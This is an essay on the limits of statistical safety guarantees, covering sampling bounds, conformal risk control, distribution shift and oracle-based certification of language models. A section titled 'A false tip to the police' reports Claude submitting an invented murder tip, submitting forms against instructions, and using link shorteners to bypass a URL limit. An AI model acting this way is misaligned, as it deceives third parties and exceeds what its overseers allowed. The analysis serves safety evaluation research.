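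This reply answers anyone who rejects sampling merely because it makes assumptions, but it doesn't show that the makers' own assumption is true. John Norton and other philosophers deny that one general principle underlies all learning from experience, and argue that each inference depends on its own facts. That fits the robot well, since centuries of experience support the assumption that rubber will grip dry stone next year, while the assumption that the pavements will hold the same things next year is much weaker. The makers can check the weaker assumption by asking the council what shelters it plans to build and whether any scooter company has applied for a licence. The answers would be better evidence about January than another 3,000 trips in July. But to use them, the makers need to know how shelters and scooters affect the robot, and that knowledge is a partial world model.

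### Counting in decades

A more ambitious defence treats the upheavals as part of the process. Over a century a city acquires trams, cars, traffic lights and rental scooters. Each is new when it arrives, but the amount of change may be roughly the same from decade to decade. If so, the makers could count each decade, rather than each trip, as one trial, and rare upheavals would be part of what they sample.

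The trouble is that longer trials are fewer. Suppose a fleet of robots has run for ten years without causing a serious injury. The same record gives very different limits depending on the unit:

| Trial | Trials in ten years | Limit on the chance of an injury per trial, at 95% confidence | Clean record needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3,650 | 0.08% | 299 days |
| Month | 120 | 2.5% | 25 years |
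| Year | 10 | 26% | 299 years |
| Decade | 1 | 95% | 2,990 years |

With a decade as the trial, ten years of data is a sample of one, and the limit rules out almost nothing.

The shorter units don't give a stronger result for the decade ahead. If each day has a 0.08% chance of an injury, the chance of at least one injury over the next 3,650 days is 95%, the same as in the bottom row. But the makers have to assume more when they count in days, because the days must be independent and alike over the whole period, while counting in decades allows any amount of change within a decade.

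The makers might try to get more trials by adding cities. If the cities were independent, thirty of them with a clean decade each would lower the limit to 9.5% per city and decade. But the same companies send the same scooters to all of them within a few years, and the robots all receive the same software updates. For upheavals of this kind, thirty cities may provide little more evidence than one.

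Zabell's urn doesn't help with so little data. If each decade is one draw, the chance that the second brings a new kind of upheaval is $\theta/(1+\theta)$. That is 9% for $\theta = 0.1$ and 91% for $\theta = 10$, and we can't tell from a single decade which value is right. Schipper, discussing inventions that could devastate civilization, says that human history is too short to supply the data, so such probabilities are best treated as personal judgments.

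Even with 2,990 years of records, the makers would have to assume that the coming decade will be like the earlier ones. Lengthening each trial from a trip to a decade therefore replaces an assumption about trips with one about decades, and leaves less data to check it.

### Five things a guarantee may hold fixed

People who argue about whether a guarantee "assumes a closed world" often conflate largely unrelated assumptions. The table lists five of these separately and compares a proof based on a world model, like the one for moving obstacles, with a distribution-free bound.

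| Assumption | For the robot | Does the proof fix it? | Does the distribution-free bound fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of outcomes | What kinds of obstacle exist and how they can move | Yes | No |
| Process | How often each condition arises | Only the laws of motion | Yes |
| Unit of trial | One trip | No | Yes |
| Definition of harm | A collision | Yes | Yes |
| Worst possible loss | The most damage one trip can do | No | Only when it limits average damage |

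Distribution-free methods do not require a list of possible outcomes, which is the assumption people usually have in mind when they criticize world models. But they assume a fixed definition of a trial, and that situations such as a crowded pavement keep occurring at the same rate. A proof about a world model needs neither assumption, because it covers every run of the model.

Only some bounds depend on the worst possible loss. A bound on how often collisions happen does not, because a scratched bumper and a death each count as one collision. A bound on the average damage per trip does, because a single unseen disaster could otherwise raise the average by any amount. The definition of harm is fixed in both columns, and more sampling cannot change that, because the makers must decide what to count before they can count it.

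## What happens to harms that nobody defined in advance?

Suppose that on one of the 3,000 test trips the robot stopped in a narrow street and held up a fire engine for two minutes. It didn't touch anything, so the trip is logged as collision-free and helps to support the limit of one collision in 1,000 trips. That limit would still be correct if the robot blocked a fire engine on one trip in 50. Another 300,000 trips would lower the limit on collisions but give no information about fire engines, because every bound of this kind applies only to outcomes that the harm predicate labels harmful.

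Keeping better records would help with this problem, although running more trips would not. If the makers kept video of each trip, they can check the videos for a harm that someone thinks of later, such as delaying an emergency vehicle. If the robot doesn't delay one in any of the 3,000 videos, the limit of one in 1,000 applies to that harm too. The makers can also list a hundred harms and count a trip as harmful if any of them occurred. If no trips count as harmful, a single limit covers all hundred harms together.

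The makers must not choose a definition of harm because no recorded trip fits it. No useful limit can hold for every conceivable definition at once. For example, no recorded trip fits the definition "a trip that differs in some detail from all 3,000 recorded trips", but almost every future trip will.

### Who decides what counts as harm for a language model?

A harmful answer from a language model is often harder to recognize than a collision, so researchers who certify language models use an *oracle*, a rule or judge that labels each answer harmful or harmless. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, allow the oracle to be a word list, a trained classifier or a group of human moderators, but every oracle they specify in their experiments is a word list.

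In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A search algorithm looks for answers that contain a listed name and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of an answer that counts as harmful can't be lower than this total. At one setting the total was about one in 1.7 million, while ordinary sampling gave an upper limit of 4.9%.

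Both figures measure only whether the three names appear, so a dangerous answer that avoided them would count as harmless. The list also flagged an answer that named the explosive as an ingredient of itself, which would not help anyone make it.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate lower and upper limits on the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer. Their program explores possible answers in order of probability and applies the oracle to each complete one. If answers with a total probability of 12% have broken the rule, 70% have passed and 18% remain unexplored, the chance of a harmful answer is between 12% and 30%. They call a prompt risky if the lower limit is above 10%. They then draw 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests combined with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, and use the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to bound the share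 of risky prompts in the whole set.

| Harm | What decides | Share of prompts that are risky, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing a private email address | A list of 3,294 addresses from the energy company Enron | At least 42% for each of five models |
| Writing insecure code | Pattern-matching rules for the languages C and C++ | At least 27% for each model |
| Toxic language | A classifier called Detoxify | At least 14% for the best model and about 90% for the worst |

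An incomplete list matters less here than in the robot's case, because these results are lower limits on harm. If a model also reveals phone numbers, which the list of addresses doesn't include, the true share of risky prompts can only be higher than 42%. But the same method can certify prompts as safe, and those results depend on the rule being complete. It certified 142 of 300 prompts as safe from toxic language for the small model Qwen3-4B. Those certificates cover only the toxic language that Detoxify detects in the first 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) of an answer.

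The choice of harm also affects how models compare on safety. Gemma-3-12B had 281 risky prompts for toxic language, compared with 54 for Qwen3-4B. For insecure code, the counts were closer, at 117 for Gemma and 103 for Qwen.

On toxic language, the program used less computation than a method based on sampled answers and certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. This greatly improves the measurement of how often a model breaks a given rule, but it doesn't improve the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle.

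*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language for writing such tests. The user describes a set of situations as a graph, the program draws random prompts from it, and an external judge labels the model's answers. One test found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gives incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Another, using Wadhwa and colleagues' method, found at least a 24% chance that Qwen3-4B reveals private email information under hostile prompts.

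Chaudhary and colleagues accept that such results are sensitive to the judge's accuracy, but treat better judges as a separate research problem. That is a sensible way to divide the work, although a regulator who relies on the certificate needs both the certification method and the judge to be right.

### When the judge also does the filtering

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies an upper limit on harm, but the actual harm can exceed that limit if the judge misses some of it. A *guardrail* model, trained to recognize unsafe text, checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the guardrail flags a claim, the program deletes it and tries again. The certificate limits the average risk score of the finished answers. In tests on hostile prompts, every configuration certified for a limit of 0.10 stayed below it.

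Unless they state otherwise, Kang and colleagues use the same guardrail to steer the answers and to score them. A harmful answer that the guardrail considers safe therefore passes the filter and then gets a good score. The filter also makes such answers more common. Suppose that 57% of a model's raw answers to a prompt are harmless, 40% are harmful answers that the guardrail catches, and 3% are harmful answers that it misses. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the basic version of their filter keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. The missed answers then rise from 3% of the raw answers to 3 in 60, or 5%, of the accepted ones, all of which the guardrail scores as harmless.

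The filter has still reduced total harm from 43% to 5%, which is worthwhile, but the certificate can't show the remaining 5%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers they rely on "may be incomplete or biased in practice".

### How much do a judge's mistakes matter?

A harmful answer either gets a flag or is one of the judge's mistakes, so

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr(\text{flag}) + \Pr(\text{judge is wrong}).$$

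Suppose a judge flags none of 3,000 sampled answers, which puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the flag rate. Lamb and colleagues' best PAC-Bayes bound on a judge's error rate was 16.9%. If both limits apply to the same kind of answers, the limit on the rate of harm is their sum, 17.0%. Confidence in that limit is 90% because either of the two could be wrong. Sampling ten times as many answers would lower it only to about 16.9%.

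This is a worst case, since many of the judge's mistakes may be false alarms. A limit on the share of harmful answers that the judge misses would be more useful. If the judge misses at most a fifth of them, the limit on harm is 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%. But estimating that share requires a collection of harmful answers that people identified without the judge's help, and that collection won't include kinds of harm that nobody thought of.

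A good rule can also fail because developers apply it to the wrong text. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often judge safety by that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two such models on programming tasks. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

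### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes harms involving Claude, the company's family of language models, that few people would have listed in advance. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

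Claude's instructions included a list of forbidden actions, but the list did not rule out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude must never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive.

Choosing pages at random is close to what a statistician would want. With enough pages, Anthropic could have calculated a valid upper limit on how often Claude breaks one of the listed rules. Unless someone read "destructive" broadly, the false tip would have counted as a success and slightly lowered that limit.

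In a different evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. This broke an existing rule, so a count of violations would have included the mistake.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the cases minimal. That may be right, but the police did not say why it went there, so it's hard to know whether the next tip would also go to spam.

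Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such actions. In a test, the tools blocked every reported case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would catch new kinds of harm. Some of the reported actions would also be hard to anticipate. For example, several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on web address length, and most uses of such services are harmless.

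### Would a broader definition help?

The makers could define harm as any outcome that a person later objects to. They would not have to foresee problems involving fire engines, for example, because a complaint from the fire service would make those problems count as harms.

Complaints take time, though, and people can complain only about what they know. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Until then the police didn't know there was anything to object to. A fleet that makes 5,000 trips a day would make 360,000 in 72 days. People also complain about harmless things. If one trip in 20 irritates someone enough to complain, the limit can't fall below 5%, however safe the robot is.

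Human raters could watch the recordings instead and flag anything that looks harmful. If each trip lasts half an hour, watching all 3,000 once would take 1,500 hours. Raters will also flag some harmless trips by mistake. If they do this for 1% of harmless trips, a harmless robot would get about 30 flags, and the 95% confidence upper limit on the rate of harmful trips would rise from 0.1% to about 1.4%. More trips would bring that limit closer to 1%, but not below it.

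A majority vote among three raters would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent. It would still miss harms that all three overlook, such as a fire engine stuck just out of the camera's view.

Human raters are impractical for some methods. Nazeri and colleagues allow them in principle, but their algorithm may need labels for about 10,000 partial answers to a single prompt at the larger of the search settings they used.

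Another option is to train a classifier on examples of harm and let it generalize. A classifier trained on examples of robots blocking ambulances, wheelchairs and doorways may well flag a robot blocking a fire engine, even if nobody listed that harm. This ability is the strongest argument for learned definitions, but it is hard to measure, because the classifier's error rate on labelled examples covers only the kinds of harm that people recognized when they labelled them.

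A learned definition of harm also has to stay fixed during the test. Chaudhary and colleagues require a judge's behaviour to stay constant across trials, since otherwise the results don't all have the same distribution. If developers retrain the classifier after each complaint, they have to freeze the new version and repeat the count. They can do this with saved recordings, except the ones they used for training.

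### Counting more than the harm itself

The makers can also choose a *conservative proxy*, a broader event that is easier to recognize and includes the harm they worry about. They might count every trip on which the robot stands still in a road for more than ten seconds. If the robot blocks fire engines only on such trips, a limit on how often those trips happen also limits how often trips with a blocked fire engine happen.

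If the robot makes such a stop on 4% of trips, the limit will be above 4%, more than forty times the limit on collisions. The limit covers blocking a fire engine only if every case of blocking involves such a stop. This assumption can fail, because a robot that crawls along in front of a fire engine blocks it without standing still. To choose a proxy that includes the harm, the makers need to understand how the harm comes about, so they need a partial world model.

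Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a specification of acceptable effects, which suggests treating any effect it doesn't list as a violation. An omission from the list then causes a false alarm, which is usually less serious than a missed harm. But something unlisted happens on nearly every trip, such as a pigeon flying off or a child stopping to wave, so almost all 3,000 trips would fail under a strict rule. The makers could describe acceptable effects more loosely, for example as "other people carry on unhindered", but then a human or an AI judge has to decide what counts as hindered.

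The same trade-off applies to Claude. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip but would also have stopped Claude from using most search boxes, which are forms too. Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. This should prevent false tips during those evaluations, but Anthropic can no longer use them to see how Claude would behave on live sites.

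### How bad can one trip be?

The council may care more about the average cost of the damage than about how often collisions happen. *Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits this kind of average.

The makers need a setting that they can adjust from less to more cautious, such as the robot's top speed, and a way to calculate what each past trip would have cost at every setting. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ past trips at setting $\lambda$, $B$ the largest loss that a trip can cause, and $\alpha$ the average loss that the council will tolerate. The makers choose the least cautious setting for which

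$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If the trips are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next trip is then at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the makers already knew the loss on the next trip at every setting. They could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ trips was at most $\alpha$. The next trip is statistically no different from the others, so its expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$. Because they don't know the next trip's loss, the rule uses the largest possible loss, $B$, in its place. This can make the chosen setting more cautious, but never less.

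The proof requires that more caution never increases the loss on any trip. This may be false if the loss includes delays, because a slower robot might do less damage in collisions but hold up more fire engines.

Conformal prediction is a special case. If a pedestrian outside the circle counts as a loss of 1 and one inside it as 0, then $B$ is 1. With 999 past encounters and $\alpha$ at 1%, the rule allows nine misses, which gives the same circle as the 990th smallest error.

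When the loss is the cost of damage, $B$ is much larger than $\alpha$. Suppose the council tolerates average damage of £1 per trip and the worst possible trip costs £1 million. After 3,000 trips without any damage, the left side of the rule is £1,000,000 divided by 3,001, or about £333, so no setting can pass, however cautious. To reach £1, the makers need 999,999 trips without damage, which would take a fleet making 5,000 trips a day about 200 days.

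That is enough only for a guarantee that holds on average over possible samples. For 95% confidence, they would need about three million clean trips, calculated the same way as the limit on collisions.

### Why an average needs a cap

A smaller $B$ makes a certificate easier to obtain but can hide rare, severe damage. If the makers count any damage above £3,000 as £3,000, their 3,000 clean trips are enough to certify an average of £1. If one trip in 10,000 causes £5 million of damage and the rest cause none, the true average is £500 per trip. The capped average is only 30 pence, so the certificate is still correct for the capped loss. The 3,000 test trips would probably not include one of these disasters.

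Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no method can do without the cap. If a method gives an upper limit on the average loss that is correct with 95% confidence for every distribution with a finite average, it must return a limit of infinity at least 95% of the time, even for a robot that never damages anything.

The proof resembles the argument against exact conditional coverage. It compares the first city with an imaginary second one, identical except that one trip in three million starts a fire costing £3 billion. These fires raise the average loss by £1,000 per trip. But 3,000 test trips in the second city have a 99.9% chance of including no such fire. Without one, they look just like trips in the first city. A method that is valid in the second city must give a limit of at least £1,000 there with its stated confidence, so it must do so almost as often in the first.

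The argument holds whatever the fire costs. If the fire costs ten times as much, the limit has to be at least £10,000, and the required limit keeps rising with the cost, without bound. Making the fire rarer as well as more expensive removes the small remaining difference between the two cities.

The makers could assume a limit on how much losses vary instead of a limit on the largest loss. That would also give a finite answer, but 3,000 trips can't confirm the assumption, because the disasters that would violate it are too rare to appear in the sample. A cap on losses is therefore another kind of closure, in which the makers give no weight to anything worse than $B$.

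Kang and colleagues' guarantee ignores severity, as a count of collisions does, and so avoids the problem. Their proof requires risk scores that never exceed 1. The score measures how likely an answer is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do, so an insult and a workable plan for a massacre could both score close to 1.

Physics can sometimes justify a cap. A 40-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about as much energy as a 4.5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre, which limits the damage it can do by hitting something. The makers can calculate this without test trips. But the cap covers only damage from the robot's own impact, not harms like the one in Tallinn, where passengers fell because their bus braked.

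## How far can a guarantee fall when the distribution changes?

If a glass shelter is built after the last test trip, the robot's guarantee becomes weaker but still has some force. If trips in use differ only slightly from the test trips, the collision rate can rise only slightly, and the limit on that rise follows from one definition.

Let $P$ be the distribution of trips during the tests and $Q$ the distribution in use. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

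$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

A collision is one such event, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than this distance. Therefore

$$Q(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{collision}) + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The same argument works for any harm predicate and extends to average damage. If no trip can cost more than $B$, the average rises by at most $B$ times the distance. With a cap of £1 million and a distance of 0.1%, a certified average of £1 per trip could rise to £1,001.

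This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because we can always construct a $Q$ that reaches it exactly by moving probability from safe trips to collisions.

### Why tight guarantees are fragile

Suppose a share $q$ of trips is of a new kind on which the robot always fails, while the rest are like the test trips. If the certified limit is $p$, the limit in use is

$$(1-q)\,p + q.$$

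| Certified limit | Share of new trips | Limit in use | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.98% | 3 times |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 times |
| One in 1,000 | 2% | 2.1% | 21 times |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% | 1,000 times |

New trips add almost the same amount to the failure rate whatever the certified limit, so a tighter guarantee can be outweighed by a smaller share of them. A share equal to the certified failure rate is enough to double that rate. A council that accepts a 1% failure rate can ignore events that happen once in 100,000 trips, but for a one-in-a-million guarantee those events matter more than everything in the sample.

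If the robot fails on only a tenth of the new trips instead of all of them, the last term falls from $q$ to $q/10$. The robot never failed on obstacles that were new to it during the tests, but this supports a figure that low only if next year's new obstacles are no harder.

A guarantee can also weaken when the correct answer for the same input changes. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) bounds a learned classifier's new error rate by its old error rate plus two terms: the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and the average difference between the old and new correct answers for the same input. For the robot, a new shelter changes the input, while worn brakes change what happens on a familiar street. Makers who check only that the streets look the same would miss the worn brakes.

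### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

The additive bound also applies to the robot's circles around pedestrians, as long as all the old encounters come from one distribution and the new encounter comes from another. For any fixed radius, the chance that the new forecasting error falls within it drops by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This holds for whatever radius the old errors produce, so if that distance is 2%, circles built for 99% coverage still cover at least 97% of pedestrians.

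Real data may drift gradually, or each encounter may depend on the last. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found a bound that needs no assumption about how the data arise. They consider what happens if the new encounter trades places with the $i$-th old one. Let $R(Z)$ be the full list of scores and $R(Z^i)$ the list after the swap. If the target miss rate is $\alpha$, the coverage is at least

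$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the weight that the method gives to encounter $i$, which is $1/(n+1)$ in ordinary conformal prediction.

The proof adapts the ranking argument. Under exchangeability, the new score is no more likely than any other to be among the largest 1%. Without exchangeability, its probability of being there can exceed that of encounter $i$'s score by at most the distance between the original list and the list with the two swapped. Averaging over all the encounters gives the bound.

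For independent encounters, each term is at most twice the distance between encounter $i$ and the new one, because a swap changes two places in the list. The bound needs this factor of two to cover so many kinds of change.

The distances are between lists of scores, not between the raw data, so a change in the data that leaves the scores unchanged doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the first week of winter, for example, everyone on the pavement puts on a coat. Every camera image may then be unlike any summer image, so the distance between the images is close to 1 and a bound based on them would be useless. But if the software forecasts people in coats as accurately as people in shirts, the scores have the same distribution as before and the circles lose no coverage. The makers still need some reason to believe that the scores won't change, either from winter encounters or from knowing how the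 forecaster works.

The weights help when the makers suspect a change but don't know when it happened. Suppose conditions changed completely 500 encounters ago, so 499 of the 999 stored errors are out of date. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 50 percentage points. If each encounter instead counts 0.5% less than the one after it, the outdated errors carry less than 8% of the total weight, and coverage stays at or above 91%. The makers must choose the weights without looking at the errors. The circles may also grow, because the weighting reduces the effective number of errors.

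Weighting can't help on the first day after a change, because there are no encounters from the new distribution to weight more heavily. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the new case is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### A tighter measure of change

Total variation distance counts differences that have no effect on coverage. Suppose new software rounds each forecasting error to the nearest centimetre. The old errors almost never fell exactly on a whole centimetre, so the distance between the old and new error distributions is close to 1, even though the errors have hardly changed.

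Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, replace total variation with a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of intervals. This suits conformal prediction, where coverage depends on whether the new score falls in an interval. The modified distance is never larger than total variation. In the rounding example, if no half-centimetre range contains more than 1% of the old errors, the modified distance is at most 2%.

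The paper's main theorem applies when the old scores are independent draws from one distribution. The paper also proves a version for scores from different distributions, with an extra term that grows as those distributions differ more.

Paul and Kuchibhotla nevertheless call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction "debatable". The correction would have to be close to zero to be useful, and collecting more old data doesn't reduce it. With data from a million summer trips, the makers would know summer almost perfectly, but the distance between summer and winter would be the same. The bound is also a worst case, so the measured losses covered in the next section may be smaller.

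### Repairs that need some earlier experience

Many methods for adjusting a guarantee to an expected change start by *reweighting* the sample. Rain fell on 150 of the 3,000 test trips, or 5%. If the makers expect rain on 25% of winter trips, they can count each wet trip five times and each dry trip about 0.8 times.

Reweighting assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of conditions changes but the chance of a collision under each condition stays the same. Even then, the limit on the collision rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, because all the collisions the certificate allows could happen in the rain. In general, if no situation becomes more than $C$ times as likely, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of $C$.

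This is far better than the additive bound when the certified rate is tiny. With $C=5$, a one-in-a-million guarantee becomes five in a million rather than one in 1,000. But $C$ has to be finite. If snow was impossible in the test season, snowy trips had probability zero in testing, and multiplying zero by any finite $C$ still gives zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the method as "inapplicable when the target domain is not covered by the source".

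*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) treats the new case as a weighted draw from a pool of the old cases and the new one. Because people rarely know the weights, the paper allows each true weight to lie within a range around its estimate and widens the forecasts to match. For a situation that was impossible before, such as snow, the correct weight would fall entirely on the new case, and the forecast would exclude nothing. That forecast would correctly reflect the lack of relevant data, but developers who estimate the weights from data without snow have no way to arrive at it.

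Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound for conformal prediction. If a share $\epsilon$ of the old data is arbitrary contamination and the rest comes from the future distribution, the miss rate is at most $\alpha/(1-\epsilon)$. This bound suits a city that has removed its glass shelters, because the old data include cases that no longer occur, but not a city that has just added them.

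A different approach is to protect against every distribution within some *radius* of the sampled one. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

If $P$ gives an event zero probability and $Q$ does not, the divergence is infinite, so no finite radius includes $Q$. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, has the same property. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe this as a limitation of the whole family of f-divergences. (Total variation is usually counted in that family and is an exception.)

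A small change in the distribution can greatly weaken a tight guarantee, even if it introduces no new kinds of event. If the new distribution is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 from the original, a certified failure rate of one in a million could rise to about one in 4,400.

### Sets that admit new situations near the old ones

The *Wasserstein distance* allows for events that have never happened before. If two distributions are piles of sand, it is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other. A limit of one millimetre on this distance allows every one of the robot's forecasting errors to grow by a millimetre, or one error in 1,000 to grow by a metre. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) uses this distance to choose designs that meet their permitted failure rate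 under every distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled one.

*Lévy–Prokhorov* sets limit small and large changes separately. Most of the probability may move by at most $\varepsilon$, while a share $\rho$ may move anywhere. Aolaritei and colleagues show that a change of this kind in the raw data produces the same kind of change in the scores, where it is much easier to handle. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning for robots, explains that $\rho$ raises the quantile level used to set the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed margin to the threshold.

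Suppose the robot's makers allow for forecasts being up to 10 centimetres worse, and for one encounter in 200 being arbitrarily bad. For 99% coverage, the radius must then be the 995th smallest of the 999 old errors, instead of the 990th, plus 10 centimetres. If the 995th is 1.1 metres, the radius is 1.2 metres. Once $\rho$, the share of arbitrarily bad encounters, reaches 1%, the radius must be infinite, because those encounters alone could account for every miss that the guarantee permits.

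For the scenario approach, Erdoğan and Iyengar introduced *ambiguous chance constraints* in 2006, which require a design's failure rate to stay below the limit under every distribution within a distance $\beta$ of a reference distribution. The makers draw scenarios from the reference distribution, and the design has to work in each scenario and in everything within $\beta$ of it. If a snapshot shows a bollard, the robot must also avoid the bollard when it stands slightly to the left or right.

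That method measures the distance between distributions with the Prohorov metric, in which the same number $\beta$ limits both how far most of the probability can move and what share can move anywhere. The protection therefore depends on the choice of unit. If position is measured in metres, a $\beta$ of 0.01 lets 1% of the probability move anywhere and the rest move up to one centimetre. Measuring in centimetres leaves the 1% unchanged but reduces the limit on the rest to a tenth of a millimetre.

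Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, note that each ball contains infinitely many conditions, which generally makes the problem too hard to compute. They return to a finite list of scenarios by assuming that no condition becomes more than $C$ times as likely as under the reference distribution. One way to apply this is to aim for a failure rate $C$ times lower in the sample. With $C=5$, the robot would need about 23,800 scenarios instead of 4,764. But the assumption again excludes any condition that had zero probability under the reference distribution.

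| Adjustment | What the makers must supply | Can it cover a kind of shelter that didn't exist during the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The share of trips that may change | Yes, up to that share |
| Reweighting | How much likelier each condition becomes | No |
| Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared set | A radius | No |
| Wasserstein set | A radius and a measure of distance | Only if the new trips are close enough or rare enough |
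| Lévy–Prokhorov set | A small distance and a free share | Yes, if they are close or within the free share |

With the last two methods, the makers must decide how far a glass shelter is from a brick one. The two may have the same shape and position, but a sensor whose signal passes through glass would produce almost entirely different readings for them. Makers who measure distance by shape would place the glass shelter well inside the set, and their guarantee would be wrong.

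### What footage of winter can't show

The makers could film the streets in winter before sending any robots out. They would then have summer trips with known outcomes and winter images without outcomes. Predicting winter outcomes from this data is a case of *domain adaptation*. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that some popular assumptions are not enough to solve this problem.

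A guarantee for a changed distribution can rely on three assumptions: the old and new inputs look similar, some simple rule works well on both, and the same input always has the same correct answer. If either of the first two is missing, the remaining two can't guarantee success for any algorithm, however much data it has. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that the error can exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than tossing a coin.

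In a simple example, evenly spaced points lie along a line. The old data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled "safe", and the new data contain only the even-numbered ones, all labelled "dangerous". No point appears in both sets, so no point has two different labels. If the points are closely spaced, every stretch of the line also contains nearly the same share of each set. Yet a learner that picks the best cutoff for the old data will get almost every new point wrong.

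Like these points, no two camera images are identical. Summer and winter images can therefore satisfy the assumption that the same image always has the same outcome without this helping the makers at all. Ben-David and colleagues note that the failure would remain even if every point had a tiny probability in both sets, which would meet the requirement that nothing is wholly new.

This is consistent with the additive bound, which guarantees nothing here because the total variation distance between the odd and even points is 1. The distance that people can estimate from unlabelled data is coarser, because it compares the distributions only on a limited family of regions, such as intervals. It can be tiny even when the total variation distance is 1.

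Reweighting may even do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of problems with indistinguishable data, where reweighting greatly improves the result for one problem and ruins it for the other. The theorems apply only when there are no labelled examples from the new setting, and the survey suggests that a few could change the situation drastically. A hundred supervised trips in January may help more than any amount of unlabelled footage.

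### Is the radius a small world model?

Every adjustment that covers new events needs a number that the test trips can't supply. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that estimation under a shift "requires a known bound" on the difference between the two distributions. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) similarly argue in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* that historical data identify at best a baseline, and that people have to construct the distribution that matters for a decision.

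Some published radii do come from data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe sets whose radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Such a radius covers the error from having a finite sample of summer trips, but not the change to winter. To cover that change, the radius would have to stay large however many summer trips the makers collected.

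A radius for future change is a claim about how far the distribution of trips in the city can shift, and distributions outside the radius get no weight. In that respect it is still a closure assumption, with a wider boundary, but it assumes much less than a full world model does. When the makers allow 0.1% of trips to be new, they don't have to list the new obstacles or explain how the robot would behave near them, because they can assume that it fails on every new trip.

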